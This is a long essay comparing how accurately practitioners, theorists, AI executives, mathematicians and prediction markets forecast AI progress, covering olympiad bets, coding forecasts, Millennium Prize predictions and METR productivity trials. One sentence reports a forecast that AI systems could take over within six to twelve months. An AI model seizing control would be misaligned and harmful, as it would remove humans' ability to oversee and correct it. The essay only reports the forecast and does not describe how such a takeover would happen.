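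Yudkowsky's forecast has a better Brier score than Christiano's (0.71 against 0.85), but both men thought gold unlikely. Christiano calculated in advance that, because Yudkowsky had given gold twice the probability, Yudkowsky would gain one bit of evidence if AI won it, enough to turn even odds between the two men into two to one. If AI failed, Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit. Someone who doubts many surprising events can therefore be wrong about one in eight of them and still roughly tie with a rival who gives each event twice the probability.

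Luck also affected the result. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. Five was just enough for a gold medal, so with one more hard problem in the set, the same models might have missed it and Christiano would have won without understanding AI any better.

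Christiano discussed his low estimate before the 2025 contest, in comments quoted in Mantic's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He had competed in the olympiad himself, and he thought he had overestimated the difficulty of tasks in his own domain. He also thought that wanting to stay consistent had kept his estimate low. But he did not think these biases were the main explanation, because public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. In 2021 he first thought gold by 2025 was out of reach, then raised his estimate the same week after looking at past problems and medal thresholds.

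The disagreement is a poor test of whether practitioners forecast better than theorists. Christiano called it a test of his intuition about "a field I haven't ever worked in", since he had built language models but not systems that prove theorems. One reader claimed at the time that most people working in deep learning would have put the probability above 16%. Christiano guessed that most AI academics would have sided with him, but nobody had surveyed either group.

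Yudkowsky also made a much bolder failed prediction in a 1996 essay, which described AI doubling its own speed at ever shorter intervals. Boys Who Cried AI, a catalogue of failed predictions, gives 2021 as the predicted date, but the passage it quotes contains no year. He was a teenager when he wrote the essay, so a reader could reasonably give it little weight, but anyone who excludes it should also exclude other people's early mistakes.

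In 2022 Christiano said that losing the olympiad bet might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. He has since become much more alarmed. In November 2026 he predicted very rapid progress and said AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

### Marcus and LeCun on the limits of language models

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is a prominent critic of large language models. He has more hands-on experience than most theorists, having co-founded Geometric Intelligence, a machine learning company that Uber bought in 2016, but he has not trained large language models. In his March 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", he argued that making models bigger would not give them reliable understanding.

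The title was wrong if it meant that progress was about to stop. GPT-4 came out a year later and did far better on exams and programming than earlier models. The essay's narrower claim has held up longer, because much larger models still invent facts. Companies have also done more than make models bigger, for example by training them to reason at length and use tools. Marcus can reasonably say that size alone was not enough, though his opponents can reply that neural networks kept improving.

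He was more specific in March 2024, when he predicted that the year would bring several models at GPT-4's level, price wars and no robust solution to made-up facts. All three predictions were correct. He also predicted "no massive advance", with either no GPT-5 or a disappointing one. He was right about GPT-5, which OpenAI did not release until August 2025. But OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 and in December announced o3, whose score on FrontierMath changed many people's forecasts. A strict reader could call that a massive advance.

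Marcus made a clearer mistake about mathematics. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted in July 2025 that AI would soon make great progress on unsolved problems, and Marcus called this "pure fantasy", according to Todd. AI had made that progress by October 2026. Schmidt, who trained as a computer scientist but does not build models, forecast this better than Marcus, a sceptical scientist.

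Marcus has an open bet with Miles Brundage, made in December 2024. Brundage had recently left OpenAI, where he worked on policy and did not train models. The bet lists ten tasks, including following the plot of an unfamiliar film, writing legal briefs without invented cases and writing long programs without bugs. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to one Marcus chooses.

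At those stakes, Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning to break even on average. Three of the tasks are writing Pulitzer-worthy books, writing Oscar-worthy screenplays and making Nobel-worthy discoveries. Brundage loses if AI fails more than two tasks, so it must complete at least one of these three, and judges may disagree about whether it has. Marcus would win even if AI completed seven tasks, so his winning would not show that AI had made no progress.

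Yann LeCun has far more practical experience than Marcus. He developed neural networks that recognise images, shared the 2018 Turing Award, and was chief AI scientist at Meta when he made his best-known claims about language models. On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, he said that no text explains that when someone pushes a table, an object on it moves too, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn this.

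Taken literally, LeCun's claim was wrong within about a year. GPT-4, released in March 2023, and the earlier models behind ChatGPT could correctly answer questions like his about a table. Most of GPT-4's training text dated from before September 2021, so it had not simply learned from LeCun's example. Those answers do not refute the looser claim that text alone cannot teach a machine enough about the physical world to act in it as well as an animal does, and robots still learn largely from images and movement.

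In talks in 2023, LeCun offered a mathematical argument that models which write one piece of text at a time must fail on long answers. Suppose each piece has a small chance e of taking the answer irreversibly off course. The chance that an answer of n pieces stays correct is then:

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 0.1% per piece, an answer of 5,000 pieces would be correct less than 1% of the time. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that a model cannot recover from an error. Later models learned to check their work and start again when they found a mistake. METR's measurements show that they now complete programming tasks that would take a person about a week. That should be almost impossible if the formula applied to them with any realistic error rate.

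LeCun's expertise does not seem to have prevented these mistakes. He had spent his career on images and on learning without labels, and he favoured a different design for intelligent machines. He used his knowledge of neural networks to argue for a fixed limit, whereas Kokotajlo had asked only what companies would try next. But LeCun was a practitioner who did not work on large language models day to day, so his errors are weak evidence about the engineers who did.

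### Amodei and Altman

Dario Amodei led language model research at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, and few company leaders have as much technical experience. At the Council on Foreign Relations on 10 March 2025, he predicted that AI would be writing "90% of the code" in three to six months and might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came to AI as an investor and manager and has not worked as a machine learning researcher. He wrote in January 2025 that during the year "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and that they might materially change what companies produce. The table gives a separate score for each part of the two men's forecasts.

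| Forecast | Deadline | Strict reading | Loose reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed | True at Anthropic by October 2025, by Amodei's account |
| Amodei: AI may write essentially all code | March 2026 | Missed | True for some Anthropic engineers by early 2026 |
| Altman: the first agents may join the workforce | End of 2025 | Disputed | True in programming by mid-2025 |
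| Altman: agents may materially change companies' output | End of 2025 | Missed | Plausible for some software companies in early 2026 |

Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) judges that Amodei's first prediction had not come true by its deadline. A contributor to *2025 in AI predictions* thought Amodei was probably wrong but would not have been surprised if the true share of code written by AI was high. Nobody measures all the code that people and machines write, so nobody can show whether the strict version of the prediction has come true, or when.

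Amodei's wording is unclear about whether he meant all the world's code or only that of companies like his own, and whether to count short scripts that someone runs once and deletes. Even a correct figure of 90% would overstate how much of the job AI had taken over, because programmers also decide what to build, check the result and deal with failures. Anyone who concluded from the forecast that companies would soon need 90% fewer programmers would have repeated the mistake many people made with Hinton's remarks about radiologists.

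Altman's forecast is difficult to score because he wrote "may", and taken literally, a statement that something may happen is not wrong if it doesn't. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) treats the forecast as a firm prediction and marks it as missed. General-purpose agents found few users in 2025, but Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was earning more than $500 million a year by September, according to figures that Lifland and Kokotajlo cite. Companies were therefore paying for agents to do real work within Altman's deadline, though mostly in programming.

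Todd concludes that AI company leaders were the main group to overestimate progress, and only slightly. In his view, someone who took their "six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have done well. That range covers both men's loose results. It allows a delay of at most a year, far less than the 28 years by which surveyed researchers misjudged mathematics. But it also allows the wait to be up to three times as long as predicted, which is not much better than Simon and Newell's fourfold error about chess. The range is also wide, and Todd chose it after seeing what had happened.

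According to Zero Shot Press' *The Chorus of Warnings*, Amodei also told the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that AI would replace most of software engineers' work within six to twelve months, and other executives on the panel objected. The twelve months end in January 2027, so the forecast has not fully come due. Todd's allowance would extend the six-month deadline to July 2027.

### Private knowledge and the motive to promise

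Company leaders can see a model's test results months before its release, and they know how much computing power their next model will use. They can also help make a forecast come true. Amodei, for example, could encourage Anthropic's staff to write code with Claude, so he had more control over the share of code written by AI at his own company than over the share worldwide.

Company leaders also have reasons to give early dates. A reader of *The case for AGI by 2030* argued that chief executives are racing rivals and need to attract investors, so exaggerating is practically their job. The reader compared them to the heads of cryptocurrency companies and to Elon Musk when he talks about the future of his own companies. Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. AI Forecast Ledger lists that prediction as missed.

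Company leaders' access to unreleased models should make their forecasts for the next few months unusually accurate, but help much less with forecasts for several years ahead. A wish to impress investors should make their predicted dates too early however far ahead they look. Both effects seem to be present. Amodei's and Altman's predictions were close if read loosely, but they erred in the same direction, and Kokotajlo told Collier that Amodei had also been too optimistic about when AI would match people in general.

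Inside knowledge doesn't always make people optimistic. Alex Wei worked on the OpenAI model that reached gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, he recalls that a colleague asked him during his first week at the company when a model would win gold. He thought a win in 2025 was really unlikely. Wei had access to OpenAI's unreleased work, but the method that succeeded did not yet exist when he answered.

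The evidence from late 2026 gives the companies' statements more support. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic matched what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying. METR is independent and had unusual access, though outsiders cannot check its estimate. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that Anthropic also told prospective shareholders in a filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic was trying to sell shares, but a company faces legal penalties for misleading investors in such a filing, so the statement deserves more weight than a conference remark.

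The leaders' recent success could still owe a lot to the period. AI advanced faster than most people expected between early 2025 and late 2026, so anyone who habitually gives early dates would look more accurate. The same tendency helped the domain experts in the 2022 tournament on AI and hurt them on green technology. A slow year would show whether company leaders lengthen their forecasts when unreleased models disappoint them, but outsiders can't check this from the public record alone because leaders have little reason to announce poor results.

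### Too few people and too few forecasts

A famous person's reputation as a forecaster usually rests on very few forecasts. AI Forecast Ledger tracks twelve of what it calls the loudest predictions. By August 2026 only five had come due, and one of those was right. Even if the five were a random sample, that result would be consistent with a true hit rate anywhere from below 1% to about 72%. They are not a random sample, and neither are the famous mistakes of engineers.

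The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025, counting 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. Its hit rate is therefore 48%, with sampling uncertainty of roughly 36 to 60%. Judging that rate requires knowing how hard the predictions were, since someone could reach 90% with easy ones, such as that large companies will release new models.

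Kokotajlo's essay is the strongest candidate for an exception, because it made dozens of checkable predictions before most people took the subject seriously. If a hundred people had published equally detailed stories in 2021, one or two might have matched events this well by luck. Kokotajlo challenged his critics to find a more accurate story from that time. Few people wrote any, which makes luck a less likely explanation. But he wrote his for a workshop on such scenarios, so a fair test would also grade the other participants' stories.

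Famous people in the same profession also contradict one another. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls that the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed this in the 1980s among eminent Cold War analysts, who disagreed so deeply about where events were heading that he wondered what the word "expert" meant. LeCun and Amodei have both led major AI research groups, but LeCun thought language models were a dead end, while Amodei expected them to do most programming within a year or two. Practitioners as a group would look too cautious if LeCun represented them and slightly too hopeful if Amodei did.

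Who counts as a practitioner is also uncertain. Kokotajlo was a theorist in 2021 but had worked at OpenAI by the time he wrote *AI 2027*. Marcus had run a machine learning company, and Christiano was a practitioner forecasting in a field he had never worked in. Altman runs a leading laboratory but has never trained models for a living. Reclassifying two or three of these people would change which group appears to forecast better.

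## Forecasts of AI in mathematics

AI has exceeded forecasts most clearly in mathematics. Two groups had specialist knowledge that should have helped them. Machine learning researchers know how developers train the models, and mathematicians, though outsiders to machine learning, know what makes a problem hard. Results in 2026 have tested most of the forecasts that both groups have made since late 2024.

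### What mathematicians expected in 2024

Epoch AI released the FrontierMath benchmark on 8 November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians helped create its problems. Each has an answer that a computer can check and that a model has less than a 1% chance of guessing. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that none of six leading models solved more than 2% of the problems. Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had no idea how to solve the ones he looked at. Terence Tao, another medallist, expected that in the near term, solving them without a specialist would take something like a graduate student in a related field working with an AI model and algebra software. By the end of 2025, AI was solving about 40% of the problems on its own.

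In interviews around the time of the launch, Epoch AI asked four mathematicians when AI would be able to do research. Richard Borcherds, also a Fields medallist, guessed that it would overtake humans in "about ten years or so". Tao thought it very unlikely that AI would do research unassisted within three to four years, though he accepted that a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project might fully automate the work within a decade. His three-to-four-year forecast was too cautious. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, AI had made significant contributions to research on its own by July 2026, for example on the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie one unit apart.

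The mathematicians had good reasons for caution. Tao and Evan Chen, an expert on olympiad problems, pointed out that a specialised area may have only a dozen relevant papers for a model to learn from. Tao also thought models were bad at learning from a failed attempt. Mathematicians publish their best proofs and leave out the false starts, so the training data contained few examples of recovering from them.

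Epoch AI mentioned that developers could improve a model's reasoning as OpenAI had just done with o1, by using reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for reaching correct answers. None of the four mathematicians had raised this remedy. They understood the obstacles well, but judging how soon developers would overcome them required a different kind of knowledge.

### Forecasts of a Millennium Prize solution

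Machine learning researchers had that knowledge, and their forecast was far worse. In the December 2024 survey, their median date for AI solving a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. Borcherds expected AI to overtake mathematicians altogether, which should be harder than solving one such problem, about twenty years earlier. Researchers in the 2023 survey expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, which is also earlier than 2054. The two surveys had different respondents, but the order of the dates suggests that many researchers regarded such problems as beyond ordinary human work.

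Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, gave a much earlier date. In early 2025 he said his company might be a year and a half away from solving a Millennium problem, and later press reports suggested he meant the Navier–Stokes problem. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the expert panel, recalls the statement in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

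Eric Schmidt's July 2025 forecast of rapid progress on unsolved problems, which Gary Marcus dismissed as "pure fantasy", was also broadly right. Todd names Schmidt as one of the few people who predicted what happened, but reports no date or probability for scoring the forecast. Also in July 2025, traders on the small play-money market *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* put the chance of a solution between 2025 and 2029 at 55%.

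In the expert panel's second survey, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Murphy and colleagues found that the experts disagreed widely, with a quarter giving a chance below 30% and another quarter above 81%. The median forecasts for 2030 were 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters. Todd forecast a 7% chance by December 2027.

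A stricter question, Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. In January 2025, its 14 forecasters gave this a 39.3% chance of happening before 2030.

These forecasts have different deadlines, so it helps to convert each one into an average chance per year. If a forecaster gives a probability p of a solution within T years, the average yearly chance is:

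1 − (1 − p)^(1/T)

| Made in | Forecasters | Forecast | Average chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Machine learning researchers | 50% by about 2054 | 2% |
| January 2025 | Metaculus | 39% before 2030 | 10% |
| July 2025 | Play-money traders | 55% by the end of 2029 | 16% |
| 2025 | Panel experts and superforecasters | 20% by 2030 | 4% |
| 2025 | Todd | 7% by the end of 2027 | 3% |
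| June 2026 | Metaculus | 26.5% before 2030 | 8% |

The panel's forecast of 4% a year is what someone would get by ignoring AI and using the historical rate, since mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in the 25 years since the prizes began. Mayland thought that rate was too high, because the problems are on average about a century old. One solution in roughly 700 problem-years implies a chance of less than 1% a year that anyone will solve one of the remaining six.

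The last row is the most surprising, because Metaculus recorded it only three months before the first solution. The forecast probability of an event by a fixed deadline should fall as the deadline approaches, but the yearly rate also fell slightly, even though AI won olympiad gold and began to solve open problems during the seventeen months covered. The crowd had only 17 members by then, and some of them may not have looked at the question since 2024.

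### Forecasts of FrontierMath scores

On FrontierMath, the panel's median expert expected AI to reach 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected the benchmark to be saturated by then. Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030.

AI scored about 40% by the end of 2025, passing Todd's 2026 figure a year early. It reached 94% by September 2026, more than three years ahead of the panel's deadline. That may be close to the highest possible score, since Besiroglu and colleagues found errors in about one in twenty of the problems they rechecked.

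Play-money traders also did best at forecasting AI in mathematics. In July 2025, traders in the market *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath* gave the highest probability, 41%, to the correct year, 2026, and 16% to 2025.

### The results of 2026

OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The equations describe how fluids move. According to Quanta Magazine, the prize problem is whether they can break down even when the forces acting on the fluid are smooth. OpenAI's model proved that they can. It was the second Millennium problem anyone had solved, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that the company wrote the whole result in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every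 step of a proof.

Hours before the announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had described his progress on the problem with Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. Rumours spread about where OpenAI's proof had come from, and OpenAI denied all the allegations. The dispute affects who deserves credit, and perhaps forecasts that required an AI to work independently. It hardly affects the panel's question, which also counts substantial help from an AI.

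On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 more open problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the results are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases.

On 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Alpöge and Buckmaster also announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result that day. Two independent Lean organisations endorsed the Riemann proof the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Alpöge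 guided the search himself and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

In early December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reported that 32 of the 100 open problems that mathematicians discuss most had been solved in the previous six months. That was more than had been solved from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a full year was four.

### Who came closest

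Hassabis was the most accurate on the date. His year and a half, counted from the start of 2025, ended in the middle of 2026, about two months before the Navier–Stokes result. He said only that it might happen, and a rival company achieved it first. Mayland was already discussing his forecast while the problem was still open, so it wasn't selected afterwards because it had come true.

Mayland's use of Hassabis's statement shows how an outsider can benefit from an insider's knowledge. He could not judge the mathematics himself, so he tried to work out whether Hassabis was exaggerating. This assessment became the biggest influence on his forecast of 40% by 2030, about twice the panel's medians. He had expected other panellists to give the statement more weight, and suggested that some had never seen it.

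Among the forecasts with probabilities, the play-money traders made the best and the surveyed machine learning researchers made the worst. Nobody knows how many of the traders were practitioners. The mathematicians did better than the machine learning researchers, but there were only four of them, they were unusually eminent, and they had agreed to a long conversation about AI, whereas the researchers answered one question among many in a survey.

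Strict scoring could change the ranking. The panel's question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, recognises the solution. The institute requires publication, then a wait of at least two years, then general acceptance by mathematicians. A proof from September 2026 cannot qualify by the end of 2027, so the correct answer for that date will almost certainly be "no".

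Mayland noticed this rule and gave only 2% for 2027, which would give him a Brier score of 0.0004. Someone who correctly foresaw a proof in 2026 but overlooked the rule and answered 50% would score 0.25. Todd calls his 7% "woefully off", but if he was answering the panel's question, that forecast will also score well.

The same rule may have lowered the panel's forecasts for 2030, as Mayland suggests. A solution would have to be published by the end of 2028 to qualify by the end of 2030. Allowing for this two-year wait raises the experts' average chance per year from 4% to between 6% and 7%, which is still well below the traders' 16%.

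### Known answers and new results

Todd's forecast was low because he did not expect FrontierMath to saturate so fast, and because he thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having a new idea. Others on the panel also thought this gap might be large. One expert wrote that AI could apply known techniques to get new results, but only ones that top mathematicians would find very easy.

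AI did succeed less often on unsolved problems than on FrontierMath. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, by August 2026 it had solved only 3 of the 50 problems in a separate Epoch AI benchmark of unsolved questions, mostly the less interesting ones. OpenAI's 372 results in October came from about 4,000 problems, a success rate of 9%, while the best score on FrontierMath at the time was 94%.

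But the gap caused almost no delay, since the Navier–Stokes result came in the same month as the 94% score. Leech and colleagues estimate that each October result took an average of about three hours of ordinary computing on OpenAI's most expensive subscription, or very roughly $100 to $1,000. At that price, a company can try thousands of problems and keep the successes.

AI can therefore have a low success rate on each problem and still have a good chance of solving at least one. About 6% of the 4,000 attempts produced full solutions. If AI had a 6% chance of solving each of the six remaining Millennium problems, independently of the others, it would have a 1 − 0.94⁶, or 31%, chance of solving at least one. This figure is only an illustration, because the Millennium problems are much harder than most of the problems in those attempts. But a forecaster who considered only one famous problem,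 and rightly expected AI to fail at it, could easily underestimate the chance that AI would solve at least one such problem.

The panellist's claim that AI would produce only easy results has held up badly. Counterexamples, which can sometimes be found by searching, made up only 21% of the October results. In djbinder's wider count, they were a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of human results from the past decade. The arguments also surprised specialists. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer writes that one of his own tricks appeared in two "deeply creative" solutions to very different problems. Tim Santens had thought one of the other results, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, was "complete science fiction".

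In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) adds an example from his own field. In 2007 he and a colleague asked whether a certain kind of aid would let a quantum computer carry out any operation efficiently. OpenAI's model proved that it would, though most experts had expected the opposite. He also quotes his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years towards the Unique Games Conjecture and found the construction in the proof alien. These mathematicians knew the problems well and so had firm expectations about which statements were true and which methods would work, but some of those expectations were wrong.

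Another mistake was to assume that AI would have to be good at almost everything before it could solve a Millennium Prize Problem. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have said that the time to panic was when AI solved one. Mayland's 80% forecast for 2040 also rested partly on the chance of "super powerful AI" by then. Yet AI solved two of the problems while still falling short of people at other kinds of work, just as computers had become chess champions without broad intelligence. Borcherds remembered strong chess players telling him that computers would soon stop improving, and he warned against expecting the same in mathematics.

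### How far a slower trend explains the error

Like Todd, some panellists may have given too much weight to the slower trend before 2024 when they forecast AI in general. But FrontierMath did not exist before November 2024, so they had no slow early trend on that benchmark to extend.

The panel's forecasts implied slower progress than any in the benchmark's short history. In log-odds, the scale on which steady progress forms a straight line, the best score rose by about 0.7 between December 2024, when o3 scored 25.2%, and the end of 2025. Rising from 25.2% to the experts' forecast of 75% by the end of 2030 would require less than 0.4 a year, and reaching the public's forecast of 50% would require about 0.2. The actual rate from December 2024 to September 2026 was more than 2 a year.

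If the score kept rising at even the modest pace of 2025, it would reach about 96% by the end of 2030. Panellists answered before 2025 was over, so they could not have calculated exactly this, but most of them must have expected progress to slow down. They may have thought the remaining problems would be much harder than the ones AI had already solved.

### What unreleased models could have revealed

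Internal models produced most of the breakthroughs of 2026. According to thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI reported in August that an unreleased version of its Astra model had solved ten open problems at a total cost of about $2,000. Anyone who saw those results early would have had good reason to raise their forecast for the rest of the year.

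Access would have helped much less with the particular problems. OpenAI had also tried the Millennium problems by August and failed. On 10 August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that an unreleased Claude had tried and failed to solve the Riemann hypothesis. It had instead raised the proven minimum share of the zeta function's zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution. Alpöge announced his proof 102 days later.

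Secrecy also can't explain the forecasts of 2024 and 2025, because the models that solved these problems did not exist yet. The play-money traders gave much higher odds than the panel at about the same time, apparently from public information. By early 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* had stated that AI would probably soon solve problems no human had solved, citing several that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed. The Metaculus forecasters could have read that months before June, when they gave a Millennium solution an average chance of 8% a year.

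## Predicting the results of experiments

A forecast of when AI will solve a famous problem depends on future research ideas, company budgets and which problems developers choose to attempt, so someone can understand AI well and still get the date wrong. Researchers have also tested how well people predict the result of a single defined experiment or test, which requires much less guessing about the future.

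### A trial of AI coding tools

In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial to test whether AI tools made experienced programmers faster. The trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), recruited 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour to do work they already wanted to do, such as fixing bugs and adding features.

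Each developer listed tasks in advance and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. There were 136 tasks with AI and 110 without, at about two hours each. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, together with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

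The team also asked 54 machine learning experts and 34 economics experts to predict the result. The machine learning experts worked at leading AI laboratories or taught or studied at universities with leading computer science programmes, so most were probably practitioners. The economics experts were mainly academics and doctoral students, so they were outsiders. Both groups received a detailed description of the trial, including the developers' experience with AI tools, and could earn up to $50 or $100 for an accurate answer.

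The trial measured the percentage change in working time:

change = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

The table applies each group's average answer to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Source | Change in time | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Economics experts' forecast | 39% less | 61 |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less | 62 |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less | 76 |
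| Developers' estimate after the trial | 20% less | 80 |
| A forecast of "no change" | None | 100 |
| Measured result | 19% more | 119 |

AI made the developers slower, though every group had predicted it would make them faster. The machine learning experts missed by 57 percentage points and the economists by 58, a negligible difference. The developers missed by 43 points, and someone who knew nothing about AI and answered "no change" would have missed by 19.

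Becker and colleagues looked into 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers expected too much of AI, which may have led them to use it when it didn't help. They also knew their code so well that AI had little to add. The tools performed poorly on large, complicated projects, were often unreliable, and lacked the unwritten knowledge that a long-standing contributor has. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up AI-written code.

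Earlier experiments had found that AI made programmers between 21% and 56% faster, but those experiments used artificial tasks, such as writing a very basic web server. The experts' forecasts fall near the middle of that range. The experts may have relied on those results without adjusting enough for the difference between a small exercise and a mature project. Knowing how to train a language model would not have helped them much to make that adjustment.

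The developers knew the projects, and their forecasts were the least wrong. They could also tell which tasks suited AI. AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they had predicted the largest time savings, a third or more, and the slowdown grew as the predicted savings shrank. By contrast, the researchers in the 2016 survey judged the overall pace of AI progress well but knew little about which milestones would come first.

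After about 30 hours of work each in the trial, the developers still mistakenly believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. A developer does each task only once, either with AI or without it, and so can't compare the two times. Some also said that the work took less effort with AI, which could have made it feel faster.

The size of the slowdown is uncertain because the study had only 16 developers; the 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% more time. Even the low end is far from the 24% saving the developers expected.

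### The same question with newer tools

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that the returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with a range of 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with a range of 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include no effect, though both estimates suggest that AI saved time.

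METR thinks the true time savings were probably larger, because people had come to rely on AI so much that the trial no longer worked properly. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Another finished none of their tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier.

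The slowdown has therefore probably turned into a speed-up, but METR describes its data as only very weak evidence of the size of the change. The developers again seem to have known where AI would help. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) reanalysed the data and found a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

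METR later gave everyone the same task, so that people could not choose their own. They had to speed up a script for training a model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that people using Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which made them 1.8 times as fast. Everyone used AI, so this pilot cannot show how much time AI saves in total, but it suggests that results from one year's tools are a poor guide to how much the next year's will help.

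Other recent estimates depend on stronger assumptions. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, coding agents must have more than doubled researchers' effective output. Some of his colleagues disagree. METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers about how much more value they create with AI. Such reports need checking against timed work, because people in an earlier trial believed they were 20% faster when they were 19% slower.

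The experts' forecast of a 38% saving may fit the tools of 2026 better than the tools they were asked about. They misjudged what AI could do in a particular workplace at the time, but that doesn't show they would misjudge the direction of change over several years. Someone who used the measured slowdown to predict the following year would probably have been wrong too.

### Choosing between two research ideas

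Machine learning researchers regularly have to decide which of several ideas to try, and a bad choice can waste weeks. A practitioner's intuition ought to be most useful here. Wen, Si and colleagues tested this intuition in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025). They used pairs of ideas from conference papers, each pair from a paper that had compared the two on at least three benchmarks. Both ideas in a pair had the same goal, such as making a model better at reasoning. The task was to say which idea had won on more of the benchmarks, and random guessing would be right half the time.

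The team recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, the part of machine learning that deals with text. They had written an average of 19 papers, and 68% had published on the topic they were judging. Five researchers judged each of 45 pairs, spending about nine minutes per pair. The team compared them with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which it had trained further on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and connected to a tool that searched for related papers.

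| Forecaster | Pairs correct out of 45 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five researchers | 22 | 48.9% |
| Best researcher on each topic | 27 | 60.0% |
| Specially trained GPT-4.1 with search | 29 | 64.4% |

The researchers' majority vote did no better than chance. The best researchers scored 60%, but this is no evidence that some had real skill, because the team picked them by their scores on these same pairs. If five people tossed coins for nine pairs on each topic, the top scorer on each topic would average about 69%.

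The researchers shared some opinions, since they agreed with their group's majority 75% of the time, compared with the 69% expected if they had tossed coins. But these shared opinions didn't help them pick winners. Wen and colleagues found that mathematically complex ideas often misled the researchers.

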